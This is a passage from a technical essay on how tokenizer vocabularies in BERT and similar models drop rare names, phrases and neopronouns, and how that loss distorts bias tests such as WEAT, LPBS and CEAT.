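Fitting a normal curve to the scores can also mislead, because on a short list it can give a p-value below the smallest that the exact test can return. With four words a side and $d$ = 1.9, the curve gives p = 0.006, but the exact test cannot go below 0.014. Husse and Spitz report that Caliskan and colleagues sampled 100,000 divisions and fitted a normal curve to the scores. This is how they could publish a p-value of 0.00000001, which is far too small to get by counting 100,000 samples.

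A tester can recover some of the lost precision by skipping the fifth step. The test works with unequal sets if it compares means instead of sums and keeps the set sizes fixed when it reshuffles the words. With 5 names on one side and 32 on the other, the names can be divided in 435,897 ways, and the standard error of the difference is about a quarter lower than with five on each side. Bao recommends linear mixed models for results from the R package, and these models don't need equal sets either. Neither method restores the missing names, so the result still depends on the five that are in the vocabulary.

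### Why LPBS hides the loss

LPBS has a significant result for race in the same table, but its permutation test reshuffles the attributes. The race test keeps all 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, no matter how many targets the filter removes. Kurita and colleagues used one target word for each group, "black" and "white", instead of names.

LPBS gives a smaller effect size for race (0.886) than WEAT does on BERT (1.003), but the LPBS result is significant because the calculation has 50 words to divide instead of 10. By the approximation above, an effect size of 0.886 with 25 words a side gives p = 0.001. Kurita and colleagues take the significant results as a sign that LPBS is more sensitive than WEAT. The comparison for race can't establish that, because the two methods use different targets and reshuffle different numbers of words.

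Losing targets therefore makes an LPBS result less meaningful but leaves its p-value intact. A test that started with 32 names for a group can end with one word for it, and the statistics will not show the loss. Losing attributes affects LPBS the way losing targets affects WEAT.

The asterisks for LPBS in the gender tests are harder to explain. Each of these tests has eight attributes a side, so an effect of 0.850 should have a p-value of about 0.05, and even 1.126 about 0.015. Kurita and colleagues write that they averaged the scores for each attribute before permuting, but the p-values would make more sense if the same attribute had entered the test several times, for example once for each pair of targets. That would overstate the evidence, because repeated scores for one word are not independent. Husse and Spitz repeated the career and family test with the same few targets and got an effect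 of 0.54, which was not significant.

### At least eight words for each concept

The minimum of eight stimuli per concept is better understood as a convention than as a threshold. Husse and Spitz state that a concept needs at least eight for statistical significance, and they cite Caliskan and colleagues. But Caliskan and colleagues set no minimum. Most of their shorter lists have eight words because they took them from psychological tests with lists of that length. Their test of mental and physical disease has only six target words and seven attribute words per side, and they report an effect size of 1.38 with a p-value of about 0.01.

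The arithmetic partly supports the convention, because with eight words a side the smallest possible p-value is well below 0.01. But the effect size still has to be about 1.20 to reach p < 0.01, which is high on a scale that ends at 2. The math and arts test has eight words a side and an effect size of 1.06, so it doesn't reach that level.

The other reason for using several words is that many words have more than one meaning. Caliskan and colleagues used what they call small baskets of terms so that no single word would decide the result. For instance, "Bill" is one of the eight male names in the career test, but it also means an invoice, and uncased BERT has the same vocabulary entry for both. "Bill" contributes one-eighth of the average in the full set, but it would contribute half if the filter left only one other name.

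The rule is useful only if testers count the words left after filtering. A list of 32 names needs 25% coverage to keep eight, and the African American names in Kurita and colleagues' test had 16%. A list that starts with eight cannot lose any. If a list is already too short, testers can look for more words, as Husse and Spitz did when they built an alternative version of the disease test from 14 mental and 14 physical conditions.

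## Which stereotype tests shrink and which cannot be run

The same vocabulary filter can leave one stereotype test intact and remove every word from another. Husse and Spitz ran eight tests, with targets ranging from "John" to "a person with a mental health disability", and checked how much of each test remained when they kept only words in BERT's vocabulary.

| Test | Targets | Attributes | Targets a side | Lost to the filter |
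|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | flowers and insects | pleasant and unpleasant words | 25 | a third or more |
| Race | European American and African American names | pleasant and unpleasant words | 32 | a third or more |
| Career | male and female names | career and family | 8 | nothing |
| Illness | words for mental and physical illness | temporary and permanent | 6 | a third or more |
| Occupation | male and female names | jobs stereotyped as male and female | 26 | a third or more |
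| Disability | recommended and discouraged phrases | positive and negative traits | 23 | filter not applicable |
| Intersectional | names of European American men and African American women | stereotypes of each group | 12 | everything |
| Emergent intersectional | the same names | only stereotypes specific to the combination of race and gender | 12 | everything |

The career test kept all its words because its names are common ones, such as "Paul" and "Sarah". The occupation test also compares men with women, but half of its 52 names are typically African American, such as "DeShawn" and "Lakisha". The paper gives the share of each test that remained but doesn't list the surviving words. If the filter removed mainly the African American names, as it did in Kurita and colleagues' race test, the occupation test mostly compared white men with white women.

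### LPBS with three word lists

Husse and Spitz compared four methods, of which only LPBS needs single-token targets. The other three compare vectors by cosine similarity, as WEAT does, and BERT can produce a vector for any text. Two are forms of the Sentence Encoder Association Test, in which the tester puts a stimulus into a template such as "This is ____" and takes the vector of either the whole sentence (s-SEAT) or the stimulus alone (w-SEAT). For the third, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), the tester draws a Reddit comment for each stimulus and computes WEAT's effect size, does this 10,000 times, and takes a weighted average of the effect sizes.

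They ran LPBS on uncased BERT with three versions of the target lists. The full lists are the originals, and the reduced lists contain only the words left after filtering. The simplified lists, from Kurita and colleagues, use "flower(s)" and "insect(s)" for the flower test, "white" and "black" for race, "mental" and "physical" for illness, and "he", "men", "boys", "she", "women" and "girls" for both gender tests. The table gives the effect sizes, with an asterisk for p < 0.01.

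| Test | Simplified | Reduced | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Race | 0.91* | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Career | 0.54 | 1.00* | 1.00* |
| Illness | −0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Occupation | 0.99* | 0.92* | 0.95* |
| Disability | no list | cannot be run | 0.49* |
| Intersectional | no list | no words left | 0.36 |
| Emergent intersectional | no list | no words left | 0.57 |

Only the occupation test is significant with all three lists. The race test is significant with "white" and "black" but not with names, and the career test is significant with names but not with the six common words. With a fourth list of eight terms for each gender, such as "man" and "daughter", the career score is only 0.38. Any claim of racial or gender bias in BERT based on LPBS therefore needs to specify the target words.

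The flower test checks the method, because almost everyone accepts that people write more pleasantly about flowers than about insects. With the full list, LPBS barely detects this difference. The simplified score depends on the attributes as well as the targets. Husse and Spitz turned nouns such as "love" into adjectives and dropped those that had no suitable form. With the original nouns, the flower score rose from 0.41 to 0.63 and became significant, but it was still below the 0.87 that Kurita and colleagues had reported. Kurita and colleagues had justified the short lists partly by saying that the full ones gave ungrammatical sentences, but Husse and Spitz see no grammatical difference between "This flower is nice" and "This tulip is nice".

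The reduced and full lists give similar scores, but this may not mean that the filter does little harm. Husse and Spitz pool the probabilities in each target set, so common words largely determine the score. If the split names received small probabilities, removing them could hardly have changed the score, whatever BERT associates with them.

Husse and Spitz write that stronger simplification yields more significant results, but their scores support this only weakly. Two of five results were significant for the simplified lists, two of five for the reduced lists and three of eight for the full lists. The asterisk for the career test is as puzzling as those Kurita and colleagues reported for their gender tests, because an effect of 1.00 with eight attributes a side should have a two-sided p-value of about 0.05.

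### The case for cosine measures

Husse and Spitz conclude that LPBS as designed works only with simplified lists, and they doubt that those lists are meaningful. They recommend cosine-based methods where possible, and reduced rather than simplified lists for those who use LPBS. Part of their evidence comes from running CEAT on BERT with the same three lists. CEAT can handle split words and weights every word in a set equally, so it shows the filter's effect on a result more clearly than LPBS can.

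| CEAT on BERT | Simplified | Reduced | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Race | −0.22 | −0.17 | 0.20 |
| Career | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Illness | −0.47 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| Occupation | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

For flowers and occupations, the reduced lists give results close to those of the full lists, and Husse and Spitz call them reasonable approximations. In the race test, however, BERT's vectors associate European American names more with pleasant words when all the names are used, but African American names more when only the names that survive the filter are used. The illness score changes from almost zero to −0.42. A tester who can run only the reduced list therefore cannot tell whether it is a good substitute for the full one.

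Cosine methods avoid the vocabulary filter, but their results depend on which vector they use and how they represent names that the tokenizer splits. On BERT, the intersectional test gives 1.49 with w-SEAT and −0.53 with s-SEAT, although the two methods use the same kind of template and differ only in the vector they take from it. Across the eight tests on BERT, the correlation between the two methods is −0.44. Using the last piece of each split word instead of the first nearly eliminated the intersectional effect with w-SEAT but raised the CEAT score from 0.17 to 0.89.

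Husse and Spitz also favour cosine methods because they produced more significant results. For CEAT, this is partly a consequence of the 10,000 repetitions. The combined effect size is

$$\text{CES} = \frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the effect size in one repetition and $v_i$ is one divided by its variance. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{\sum_i v_i}$. If the individual effect sizes had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, and an effect of 0.02 would be four standard errors from zero. BERT's illness score of 0.02 does count as significant. In fact, CEAT gave a significant result for every test on all five models they examined, except for the gender tests on one model. The repetitions use new sentences but the same words, so a small p-value says little about whether the result would hold for other names.

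Researchers also disagree about whether vectors are the right thing to measure. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), a survey of bias metrics for language models, recommends avoiding metrics based on embeddings and testing fairness in the tasks people use a model for. Two words may have similar vectors even if BERT is not likely to predict one in a sentence with the other, and LPBS at least measures predictions. Husse and Spitz acknowledge that LPBS was the only probability-based method they examined, so its failures may not apply to others.

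### Two gaps in the published account

Both intersectional tests were left with no words, although one of their target sets consists of names such as "Andrew", "Jack" and "Peter". The filter is unlikely to have removed these names, because it kept "John", "Paul" and every other name in the career test. That also makes a capitalization error unlikely. Missing attributes don't easily explain the result either, since both tests include ordinary words such as "tall" and "confident".

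The likely cause is balancing. The other target set consists of twelve names of African American women, among them "Keisha", "Latoya" and "Yvette". If none of the twelve is in BERT's vocabulary, cutting the first set to the same size leaves both empty. This is consistent with the count by Kurita and colleagues. Nine of the twelve names also appear in the race test, where only five of the 32 African American names were in the vocabulary, and those five may all have been among the other 23. Husse and Spitz don't state the cause, so this explanation is unconfirmed. It could be tested by looking up the twelve names in BERT's vocabulary file, because if even one were there, balancing would have left one name in each set.

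Husse and Spitz also do not explain how they obtained probabilities for split words in the full lists. LPBS needs a probability for each target, and none of the 46 phrases in the disability test can be a vocabulary entry, yet the test has a score of 0.49. They do describe how they combined the vectors of word pieces for the cosine methods.

The scores rule out the simplest explanation, a lookup that returns the unknown token. *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, the documentation for Apache OpenNLP's text-processing library, warns that skipping the first stage of BERT's tokenizer turns every string missing from the vocabulary into that token. All the disability phrases would then have the same probability, so LPBS would be zero for every trait and the effect size would be undefined, zero divided by zero. The effect size would also be undefined for a version of the race test that uses labels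 such as "African American" instead of names, but that version has a score of 0.35.

A script that looked up only the first piece of each target would still produce a score, but a useless one. The disability test would compare articles, because all 23 recommended phrases begin with "a" and the discouraged ones begin with "a", "an" or "the". Using one mask for each piece and multiplying or averaging the probabilities would also give a nonzero score. The paper doesn't specify which method its code uses, and readers can't work it out from the published numbers. Until someone traces the calculation in the code, the significant disability score is not usable evidence of how BERT treats disabled people. The same is true of every other full-list score in the LPBS table except the career test's, because that test has no split names.

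When Husse and Spitz ran LPBS on Reddit comments instead of templates, only the flower, illness and disability tests returned scores for the full lists. The other five returned "not a number", an error that Husse and Spitz attribute to rare words. But the career test failed although its names are common, while the flower test worked with words such as "gladiola" and "weevil". All five failed tests have first names as targets. Three of them also had simplified lists without names, and those did return scores. Rarity may be part of the explanation, but something else about how names are handled probably contributed.

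### Would a larger vocabulary help?

Stimuli are missing from BERT's vocabulary for four main reasons, and adding more entries would solve only some of the problems.

| Cause | Example | Effect of a larger vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| The term is a phrase | "a person with epilepsy", "African American" | none while the tokenizer splits at spaces |
| The label combines race and gender | "Nigerian American girl" | none for phrases, some for names used instead |
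| The name is rare | "Nichelle" | helps, but common names get entries first |
| The trait is a compound | "fried-chicken" | none if it has a hyphen |

BERT's tokenizer splits text at spaces before it looks up vocabulary entries, so even a vocabulary of a million entries would have no usable entry for "African American". The source code of LiBai, a toolbox for training models, shows the splitting step.

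In the disability test, seven of the discouraged terms, such as "paraplegic" and "invalid", are single words once their articles are removed, and a larger vocabulary could hold all seven. The recommended terms would still have at least two words each, because they mention a person as well as the disability. A one-token test could therefore score only some of the discouraged terms, and would have no recommended terms to compare them with.

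Intersectional tests need targets that indicate race and gender together. English has a few single words that combine ethnicity and gender, such as "Latina", but none for an African American woman. Researchers instead use names that suggest both, such as "Latoya", but the tokenizer often splits them. A probe that requires one-token targets therefore excludes most of these names and all phrases. Husse and Spitz report LPBS scores of 0.36 with names and −0.76 with phrases for the intersectional test, and 0.57 and −0.58 for the emergent version. It is unclear how they scored either kind of target, so these numbers show only that names and phrases are not interchangeable.

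A larger vocabulary would help most with rare names. "Nichelle" is a single word, so a tokenizer with enough entries would keep it whole. But more common strings get entries first, and Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, found that predominantly female and non-white names are less frequent in the training text of BERT and three other models. A moderate increase in vocabulary might therefore add many predominantly white names to a race test but few predominantly non-white ones.

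A bigger vocabulary does not necessarily contain more long words. ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, has about 50,000 entries instead of 30,000, but Rami compared the two on a personal blog and found that ModernBERT's tokens tend to be slightly shorter. One reason may be that a vocabulary with capital letters and space markers can hold several versions of the same word.

Even a name with its own vocabulary entry may be hard to test if it was rare in the model's training text. Wolfe and Caliskan found that the vectors of infrequent names change less across contexts, with a rank correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its vectors across contexts as low as −0.763. A tester may learn little about the model's associations from a name whose vector barely changes with the sentence around it, and adding a vocabulary entry wouldn't add examples of the name to the training text.

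Compound traits are less of a problem for LPBS, which leaves the trait visible, than for a test that masks it. The intersectional tests include "high-status" and "fried-chicken", which cannot be single tokens because of their hyphens. They also include "darkskinned" and "bigbutt", which could be single tokens but are rarely written as one word. Shortening a compound can change the result. Guo and Caliskan, who devised CEAT, replaced "fried-chicken" with "chicken" and got −0.19 for the intersectional test on GPT-2, a left-to-right model. Husse and Spitz kept the full compounds and got 0.48, and they attribute the change of sign to this difference.

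A tester can also add the missing entries by hand. RDocumentation's *BERT_vocab* describes a function in Bao's R package that temporarily adds words or phrases, such as "artificial intelligence", to a model's vocabulary. The model has no vector for the new entry, so the function sums or averages the vectors of the entry's pieces. The model can then assign the phrase a probability in one mask slot without retraining.

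The new probability contains less information than it seems to. BERT scores an entry by multiplying its vector $e$ with a vector $h$ that the network computes for the slot, and adding a constant. Suppose a tester adds "African American" and "European American" as sums of their words, each of which is one token. Apart from the constants, the difference between their scores is

$$h \cdot (e_{African} + e_{American}) - h \cdot (e_{European} + e_{American}) = h \cdot (e_{African} - e_{European})$$

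"American" cancels out. The constants also cancel when LPBS takes the result with the attribute visible and subtracts the result with it hidden, so the LPBS for "African American" and "European American" is identical to the LPBS for "African" and "European". Using the mean instead of the sum halves every score but leaves the effect size unchanged. The test can now run on the phrases, but it still measures associations with Africans and Europeans rather than with African Americans and European Americans.

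## Whose names and group labels vocabularies leave out

When Kurita and colleagues filtered WEAT's race test for BERT in 2019, only five of its 32 African American names remained. This result comes from one short list and one model, but larger counts show a similar pattern. Tokenizers keep far more white men's names than Black women's names as single tokens, so a test limited to single-token words excludes many more names from some groups than from others.

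### Which first names are whole

Nayeem and Rafiei published the largest count of first names in tokenizer vocabularies in September 2026. They looked up 497,583 names, mostly from Florida's voter register, in 12 tokenizers. They found that 23,095 (4.6%) were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 (0.8%) were a single token in all 12. DeepSeek's vocabulary had the fewest names (4,998), and the multilingual model Aya's had the most (20,020). All 12 tokenizers belong to large generative models, not to masked language models such as BERT.

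These totals rest on a generous rule. A name counted as whole if any of eight versions, with different capitals and with or without a preceding space, was one token, but a mask slot in the middle of a sentence needs the version with a capital first letter and a preceding space. When only that version counts, the total for GPT-5's tokenizer falls from 13,575 to 6,769, and the total for DeepSeek's falls to zero. A zero would mean that DeepSeek's vocabulary has no entry for "John" in the middle of a sentence, which is hard to believe. A fault in the lookup seems more likely. If so, the figure of 4,052 is too low, because a name had to pass DeepSeek's lookup to count as whole in all 12.

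To compare groups, Nayeem and Rafiei kept 7,469 names with at least 100 bearers, of whom at least 70% had the same gender and at least 70% the same race or ethnicity. Wolfe and Caliskan had made a similar count for BERT itself in 2021, using the cased version and 3,757 names from mortgage applications. The table gives the share of names that are a single token. Because the two studies used different names, comparing rows within a column is safer than comparing columns.

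| Names mostly borne by | At least one of 12 recent tokenizers | All 12 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 64.8% | 14.9% | 61.9% |
| Asian men | 57.3% | 10.8% | 33.1% |
| Hispanic men | 37.5% | 3.6% | 32.9% |
| Black men | 25.2% | 2.9% | 56.3% |
| Asian women | 35.6% | 6.9% | 21.8% |
| White women | 35.1% | 5.0% | 30.8% |
| Hispanic women | 16.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| Black women | 12.1% | 1.4% | 8.1% |

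A white man's name is 7.6 times as likely as a Black woman's name to be a single token in BERT's vocabulary. To have eight names left after removing those that BERT splits, a tester would need to start with about 13 white men's names or about 99 Black women's names. For a test that must run on all 12 recent tokenizers, this sample has about 214 usable white men's names and about 12 usable Black women's names.

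The figure for Black men's names in BERT, 56.3%, is more than twice the share in the recent tokenizers and far above the 16% of African American names that survived in WEAT's list. The choice of names probably explains much of this. Wolfe and Caliskan assigned each name to the group with the most bearers, even if that group made up less than half of them, so their list can include names that Black and white men share. The psychologists who compiled WEAT's list wanted names that people would recognize as African American. Names that clearly signal a group are more useful in a stereotype test, but they may also be the ones that tokenizers split.

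RoBERTa's vocabulary offers even less choice of names. An and Rudinger looked for up to 30 single-token names for each combination of race and gender in a list of 5,748 names from voter files. They found 30 for every group with BERT's tokenizer. With the tokenizer that RoBERTa shares with GPT-2, they found 30 each for white men and white women, but only 12 for Black women, 10 for Asian women and 8 for Hispanic women. "Nancy" was split, which suggests they may have looked names up without a preceding space. If so, more names would be single tokens in the middle of a sentence.

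### Common among people, common in text

Tokenizers are more likely to split rare and long names, and the groups differ in how rare and how long their names are. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore estimated the odds that at least one tokenizer keeps a name whole, holding constant the name's length and the number of people who have it. Compared with white names, the odds were 0.42 times as high for Black names, 0.47 times as high for Hispanic names and 1.55 times as high for Asian names. The odds for men's names were 3.36 times those for women's names.

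By these estimates, if a white name has a 50% chance of appearing whole in the vocabulary, a Black name of the same length, with the same number of bearers and the same gender, has about a 30% chance. If a woman's name has a 50% chance, a comparable man's name has about a 77% chance.

The estimates behind these odds control only for the number of people who have a name, so they don't show that race and gender have an effect beyond frequency. A tokenizer's training depends on how often the name appears in text, which can be very different. Wolfe and Caliskan counted names in a copy of Wikipedia from around the time BERT was trained. The median white man's name occurred 28,455 times, the median white woman's name 5,968 and the median Black woman's name 1,566. If Wikipedia contains more text about men than about women, a man's name will be more likely to enter the vocabulary than a woman's name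 with just as many bearers.

For BERT, frequency in text seems to explain almost everything. Wolfe and Caliskan found a rank correlation of 0.835 between a name's frequency in the training text and whether the name was whole. This is higher than it looks, because a yes-or-no variable cannot correlate perfectly with a ranking. If a share $p$ of the names is whole, the highest possible correlation is

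$$\rho_{max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.866 when half the names are whole and lower for any other share. BERT's tokenizer therefore comes close to keeping the most frequent names whole and splitting the rest. Little is left for race or gender to explain once we know how often people write a name, though race and gender may well affect how often that is.

Names and group labels vary widely in frequency. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) reports counts for Wikipedia and BookCorpus, the two sources of BERT's training text. "James" occurs 491,860 times and "Jamal" 6,292 times. Among words related to disability, "healthy" occurs 52,631 times and "autistic" 3,343. The rarer label does not always belong to the minority, however. "African" occurs 278,533 times and "Caucasian" only 7,747, perhaps because writers seldom mention that someone is white. A filter can therefore remove the comparison group's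 label and leave the minority's label with nothing to be compared with.

### The surviving names are not a fair sample

Leaving out rare names makes a test less precise, and Wolfe and Caliskan found signs that it also skews the result. They computed a WEAT score for each name from BERT's vectors and compared the scores with the names' frequencies. Among names of non-white groups, the more frequent ones were closer to pleasant words, with a rank correlation of 0.492. A race test limited to names the vocabulary keeps whole would then understate the bias, because the missing names tend to be the ones BERT associates with unpleasant words.

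For women's names, by contrast, the more frequent the name, the more strongly BERT's vector for it leaned toward family rather than career, with a correlation of −0.553. Dropping the rare names would make BERT look more gender-biased than it is across all women's names.

The result for race depends on the word lists. It appeared with WEAT's lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, but with lists of eight words each, the correlation was practically zero (−0.021). Wolfe and Caliskan also had to average the vectors of a split name's pieces, and this averaging may explain some of the difference between common and rare names. The gender result held for all three pairs of attributes they tried, although the correlations for math and science were weaker, at about −0.3.

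Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code that the same study used to compare a name's vectors across layers of the network. After the correction, the results of this comparison were no longer significantly linked to the name's frequency. The study had used that link to argue that models overfit rare names, meaning that they learn too much from the few sentences in which a name occurs. The bug did not affect the counts of whole and split names.

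### Whole and split names inside a model

Names that the tokenizer keeps whole are also common names, so it is hard to tell whether splitting itself changes how a model treats a name. An and Rudinger tested this in 2023 with a version of BERT trained to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. They put different names into the questions and recorded which wrong answers misled the model. For "Nichelle", 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing the word "violent" misled it. Repeating this for other words gave each name a profile of 736 success rates, one for each word.

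An and Rudinger did this for 686 names, grouped by race, gender and number of tokens. For any two groups, they averaged three profiles from each and checked how often a name's profile was closer to its own group's average. Guessing would be right half the time, but for almost every pair the accuracy was close to 100%. The method distinguished whole names from split names of the same race and gender, and also Black women's names from white women's names when all of them were whole. They concluded that demographics and token count each matter.

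Near-perfect accuracy shows that the differences are consistent, but not that they are large, because many tiny differences among 736 rates are enough to separate two groups. An and Rudinger also didn't match whole and split names on frequency, so rarity could explain some of the apparent effect of token count.

Nayeem and Rafiei tried to solve this with 200 matched pairs of names. In each pair, one name is a single token in three generative models (Qwen, Llama and Ministral), and the other is two or three tokens in all of them. Both names belong to the same race and gender group, and they are as similar as possible in length and in how many people have them. Nayeem and Rafiei used half of the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to carry it out.

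In one of four tasks, the model reads a description of a fellowship applicant that ends with "In one adjective, [name] seems". The score for a name is a weighted sum of the probabilities of a few adjectives:

$$S(\text{name}) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid \text{name})\, w_a$$

The weight $w_a$ is 5.00 for "excellent", 0.94 for "promising" and −3.13 for "lacking". Moving one percentage point of probability from "promising" to "excellent" raises the score by about 0.04. Nayeem and Rafiei read these probabilities from a middle layer, before the network finishes computing its prediction. They also computed the score from the final output. The table gives the average score of the whole names minus that of the split names.

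| Task | Middle layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Clinical assessment | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.051 | 0.081 |

In the middle layer, whole names score higher in every task and in each of the eight race and gender groups. The higher scores don't show a general preference for whole names, because a high score in the clinical task means more concern about a patient's health. Most of the result comes from Qwen, which has a gap of 0.366 in the fellowship task, compared with 0.026 for Llama and 0.001 for Ministral.

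By the final output, the fellowship gap is indistinguishable from zero and two other gaps have changed sign. Stereotype tests with a mask slot use the final output, so the middle-layer result doesn't predict which way a test limited to whole names would lean. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to choose between two names, and token count did not seem to affect the choice. Name order mattered most, with models between 2.49 and 22.08 times as likely to pick the first name as the second.

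Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting causes the differences they found. They could not observe how often each name occurred in the models' training text, and that frequency may affect both whether the name gets a vocabulary entry and what the model learns about it. For example, "Chelsea" is also a football club, so the word may be much more common in text than the number of people called Chelsea suggests. A stronger design would compare names just above and just below the vocabulary cutoff, as Lesci and colleagues did for strings in general.

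Research on dialects also suggests that splitting is only part of the explanation. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine generative models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English, which tokenizers split into slightly more pieces per word. The models did worse on the African American English versions. Forcing them to read both versions letter by letter narrowed the accuracy gap in four models and widened it in five. However, the models had been trained on ordinary tokens, so the experiment tests only the effect of splitting at the time of use, and splitting during training could still have contributed to the gap.

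If a model treats common names that are single tokens differently from rare names that are split into several, results for the common names cannot be generalized to the whole group, whatever the cause of the difference.

### Newer pronouns

"He" and "she" are ideal targets for LPBS because they are among the most frequent words in English. Some nonbinary people use newer pronouns such as "xe" or "ze", known as neopronouns, which are rare in text. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, listed how a BPE tokenizer divides nine sets of them. These are four of the sets, with "he" for comparison:

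| Subject | Object | Possessive |
|---|---|---|
| he | him | his |
| xe | x + em | x + ir |
| ze | h + ir | h + ir |
| f + ae | fa + er | fa + er |
| ve | ver | vis |

Seven of the nine sets have a whole subject form, but only three have a whole object form and just one has a whole possessive, "vis". A tester could therefore compare "he" with "xe" in "____ is a programmer", but not "him" with "xem" in "The company hired ____". The tokenizer in the example is from left-to-right models, and BERT's tokenizer may split the same pronouns differently.

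Even a neopronoun that is a single token in the vocabulary can be a poor test target, because the token may be there for another reason. BERT's tokenizer splits at punctuation, so "I've" also produces the token "ve". The probability of "ve" in a masked position therefore reflects the contraction as well as the pronoun.

Ovalle and colleagues then tested whether models use these pronouns correctly. They gave Pythia, a family of left-to-right models, sentences that state a person's pronouns and then leave one blank, as in "Upon recognizing Casey, the fan asked ____ for an autograph". The four models chose the right pronoun between 73% and 97% of the time for people who use "he", but at most 0.7% of the time for people who use "xe".

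Their remedy gives better evidence about cause than the studies of names do. They added a vocabulary entry for every form of a neopronoun and trained the models further on text containing these pronouns. Accuracy rose to as much as 58.4%, compared with 14.1% after further training with the ordinary tokenizer, so keeping the pronoun whole evidently helped. This training gave the new entries their own vectors, whereas Bao's R package builds its entries from a word's existing pieces.

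But splitting can't be the whole reason for the poor results. In *MISGENDERED* (2023), an earlier evaluation of several language models, accuracy was 7.7% for neopronouns and only 34.2% for gender-neutral pronouns such as "they", a very common word. Among neopronouns, models were most accurate on "thon", even though the tokenizer in Ovalle and colleagues' study splits every form of it.

### Word loss in other languages

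Even very common Chinese words can be split into several tokens, because BERT's tokenizer puts a space on both sides of every Chinese character. "He" (他) and "she" (她) have one character each, so they fit into a single mask slot. "Doctor" (医生) has two characters, "Muslim" (穆斯林) has three, and most given names have two. A test that hides the pronoun and leaves the profession visible can therefore work in Chinese, but one that hides names or religious labels usually can't. Training on more text would not change this, because the tokenizer separates the characters before it looks anything up in the vocabulary.

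In languages with grammatical gender, vocabularies can leave out women's job titles more easily than men's. The German for "teacher" is "Lehrer" for a man and "Lehrerin" for a woman. The feminine form is longer and, for many professions, probably rarer in text, so it is more likely to fall below the vocabulary cutoff. If a tester hides the job title in "Sie ist ____" ("She is ____") and the vocabulary has only "Lehrer", the model will give "Lehrer" a low probability because the word is grammatically wrong there. That low probability would look like a stereotype about women and teaching. Running both forms of each title through the tokenizer before the test would reveal which ones are missing.

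In Greek, adjectives change with the gender of the person they describe, so a visible adjective may also reveal whether the hidden word is "man" or "woman". *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (BehnamGhader and Milios, 2022) addresses this by changing the adjective together with the group term. The two sentences in a comparison then differ in more than one word, so a score for a single masked word no longer covers the whole difference.

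Multilingual models divide one vocabulary among many languages. Hugging Face's *bert-base-multilingual-uncased* covers 102 languages with about 106,000 entries. That averages roughly 1,000 entries per language, compared with 30,000 in the English BERT, though languages with more training text contribute more entries and related languages share many. A name such as "Maria" is more likely to get its own entry because its occurrences in several languages add up, while a group label that exists in only one small language is unlikely to get one. A translated word list will therefore lose different words in each language. Differences in results between languages may partly reflect differences between the shortened lists, and comparisons between models have the same problem.

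### How multilingual studies handled split terms

Researchers who test several languages have usually chosen terms or scores that avoid the one-token limit. Bartl and colleagues, for example, masked only nouns such as "mother". That works for gender because every language has a few short, common words for it, but there are often no such words for ethnic groups.

In 2021, Ahn and Oh compared ethnic bias in BERT models for several languages, including Korean, English and Turkish. According to BehnamGhader and Milios, the study used the phrase "People from [X]", where X is a country. A country's name is often one word and needs no plural or feminine form, which makes the template easy to translate. But the template leaves out labels such as "Americans". In the Persian model, BehnamGhader and Milios found that "Americans" had a strong association with negative adjectives and "people from the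 United States" did not. For Israel, the longer phrase had the stronger association. They suggest that Iranian media often use "Americans" to mean the US government, in which case the two phrases are not interchangeable.

BehnamGhader and Milios kept terms that the tokenizer splits by scoring the whole sentence, masking one token at a time and multiplying the probabilities. The variation in scores between religions was 4.19 for the English model, 17.14 for the Greek and 20.25 for the Persian. They attribute the higher values to forum posts and similar text in the Greek and Persian training data. The tokenizers may also have contributed, because a term split into more pieces puts more probabilities into the product.

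Öztürk, Nedelchev and colleagues (2023), in *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*, translated StereoSet, a set of English test sentences, into German, French, Spanish and Turkish. Many of these sentences name the group and leave a blank for the trait, as in "The Muslim was extremely ____ in his practice", so the group label can have any number of tokens. The candidates for the blank, here "violent" and "non-violent", usually have several tokens. Öztürk and colleagues revealed each candidate's tokens one at a time, from left to right, and averaged their probabilities.

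The Turkish models had the lowest stereotyping scores. Turkish forms long words by adding endings, and a model that has seen the start of a word can often guess the ending, whatever trait the word describes. If Turkish candidates have more of these easily guessed endings, the averages for a stereotype and its opposite will be closer together. Word structure could therefore explain part of the low Turkish score.

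For vector comparisons, *The BIAS Detection Framework*, which covers languages including German, Turkish and Icelandic, lets users represent a split word by the vector of its first piece or the average of all its pieces. The framework's description of LPBS includes no such option.

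## Replacing the words or masking the other side of the sentence

To keep a single mask without dropping every name that the tokenizer splits, testers can replace the names with a few common words, leave the names visible and mask something else, or add the missing names to the model's vocabulary. All three workarounds produce a score, but none measures quite what the original test was meant to.

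### Two words in place of 64 names

Kurita and colleagues replaced WEAT's long target lists with a few common words, such as "black" and "white" for 64 first names. Their stated reason was grammar rather than vocabulary. Many of the original words made the template sentences ungrammatical, so BERT assigned these words low probabilities that varied a lot from word to word. The researchers expected a few common words to give more reliable results.

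One of their templates for the original words was "T are A", which gives the ungrammatical "tulip are gentle" if the target is singular. But they changed the templates along with the words. The simplified flower test uses "the T is A", and "the tulip is gentle" is as grammatical as "the flower is gentle". Names didn't need a new template, since "Nancy is gentle" is a normal sentence. Some sentences are still ungrammatical with the new words, such as "the flower is vacation", because the pleasant attributes include nouns.

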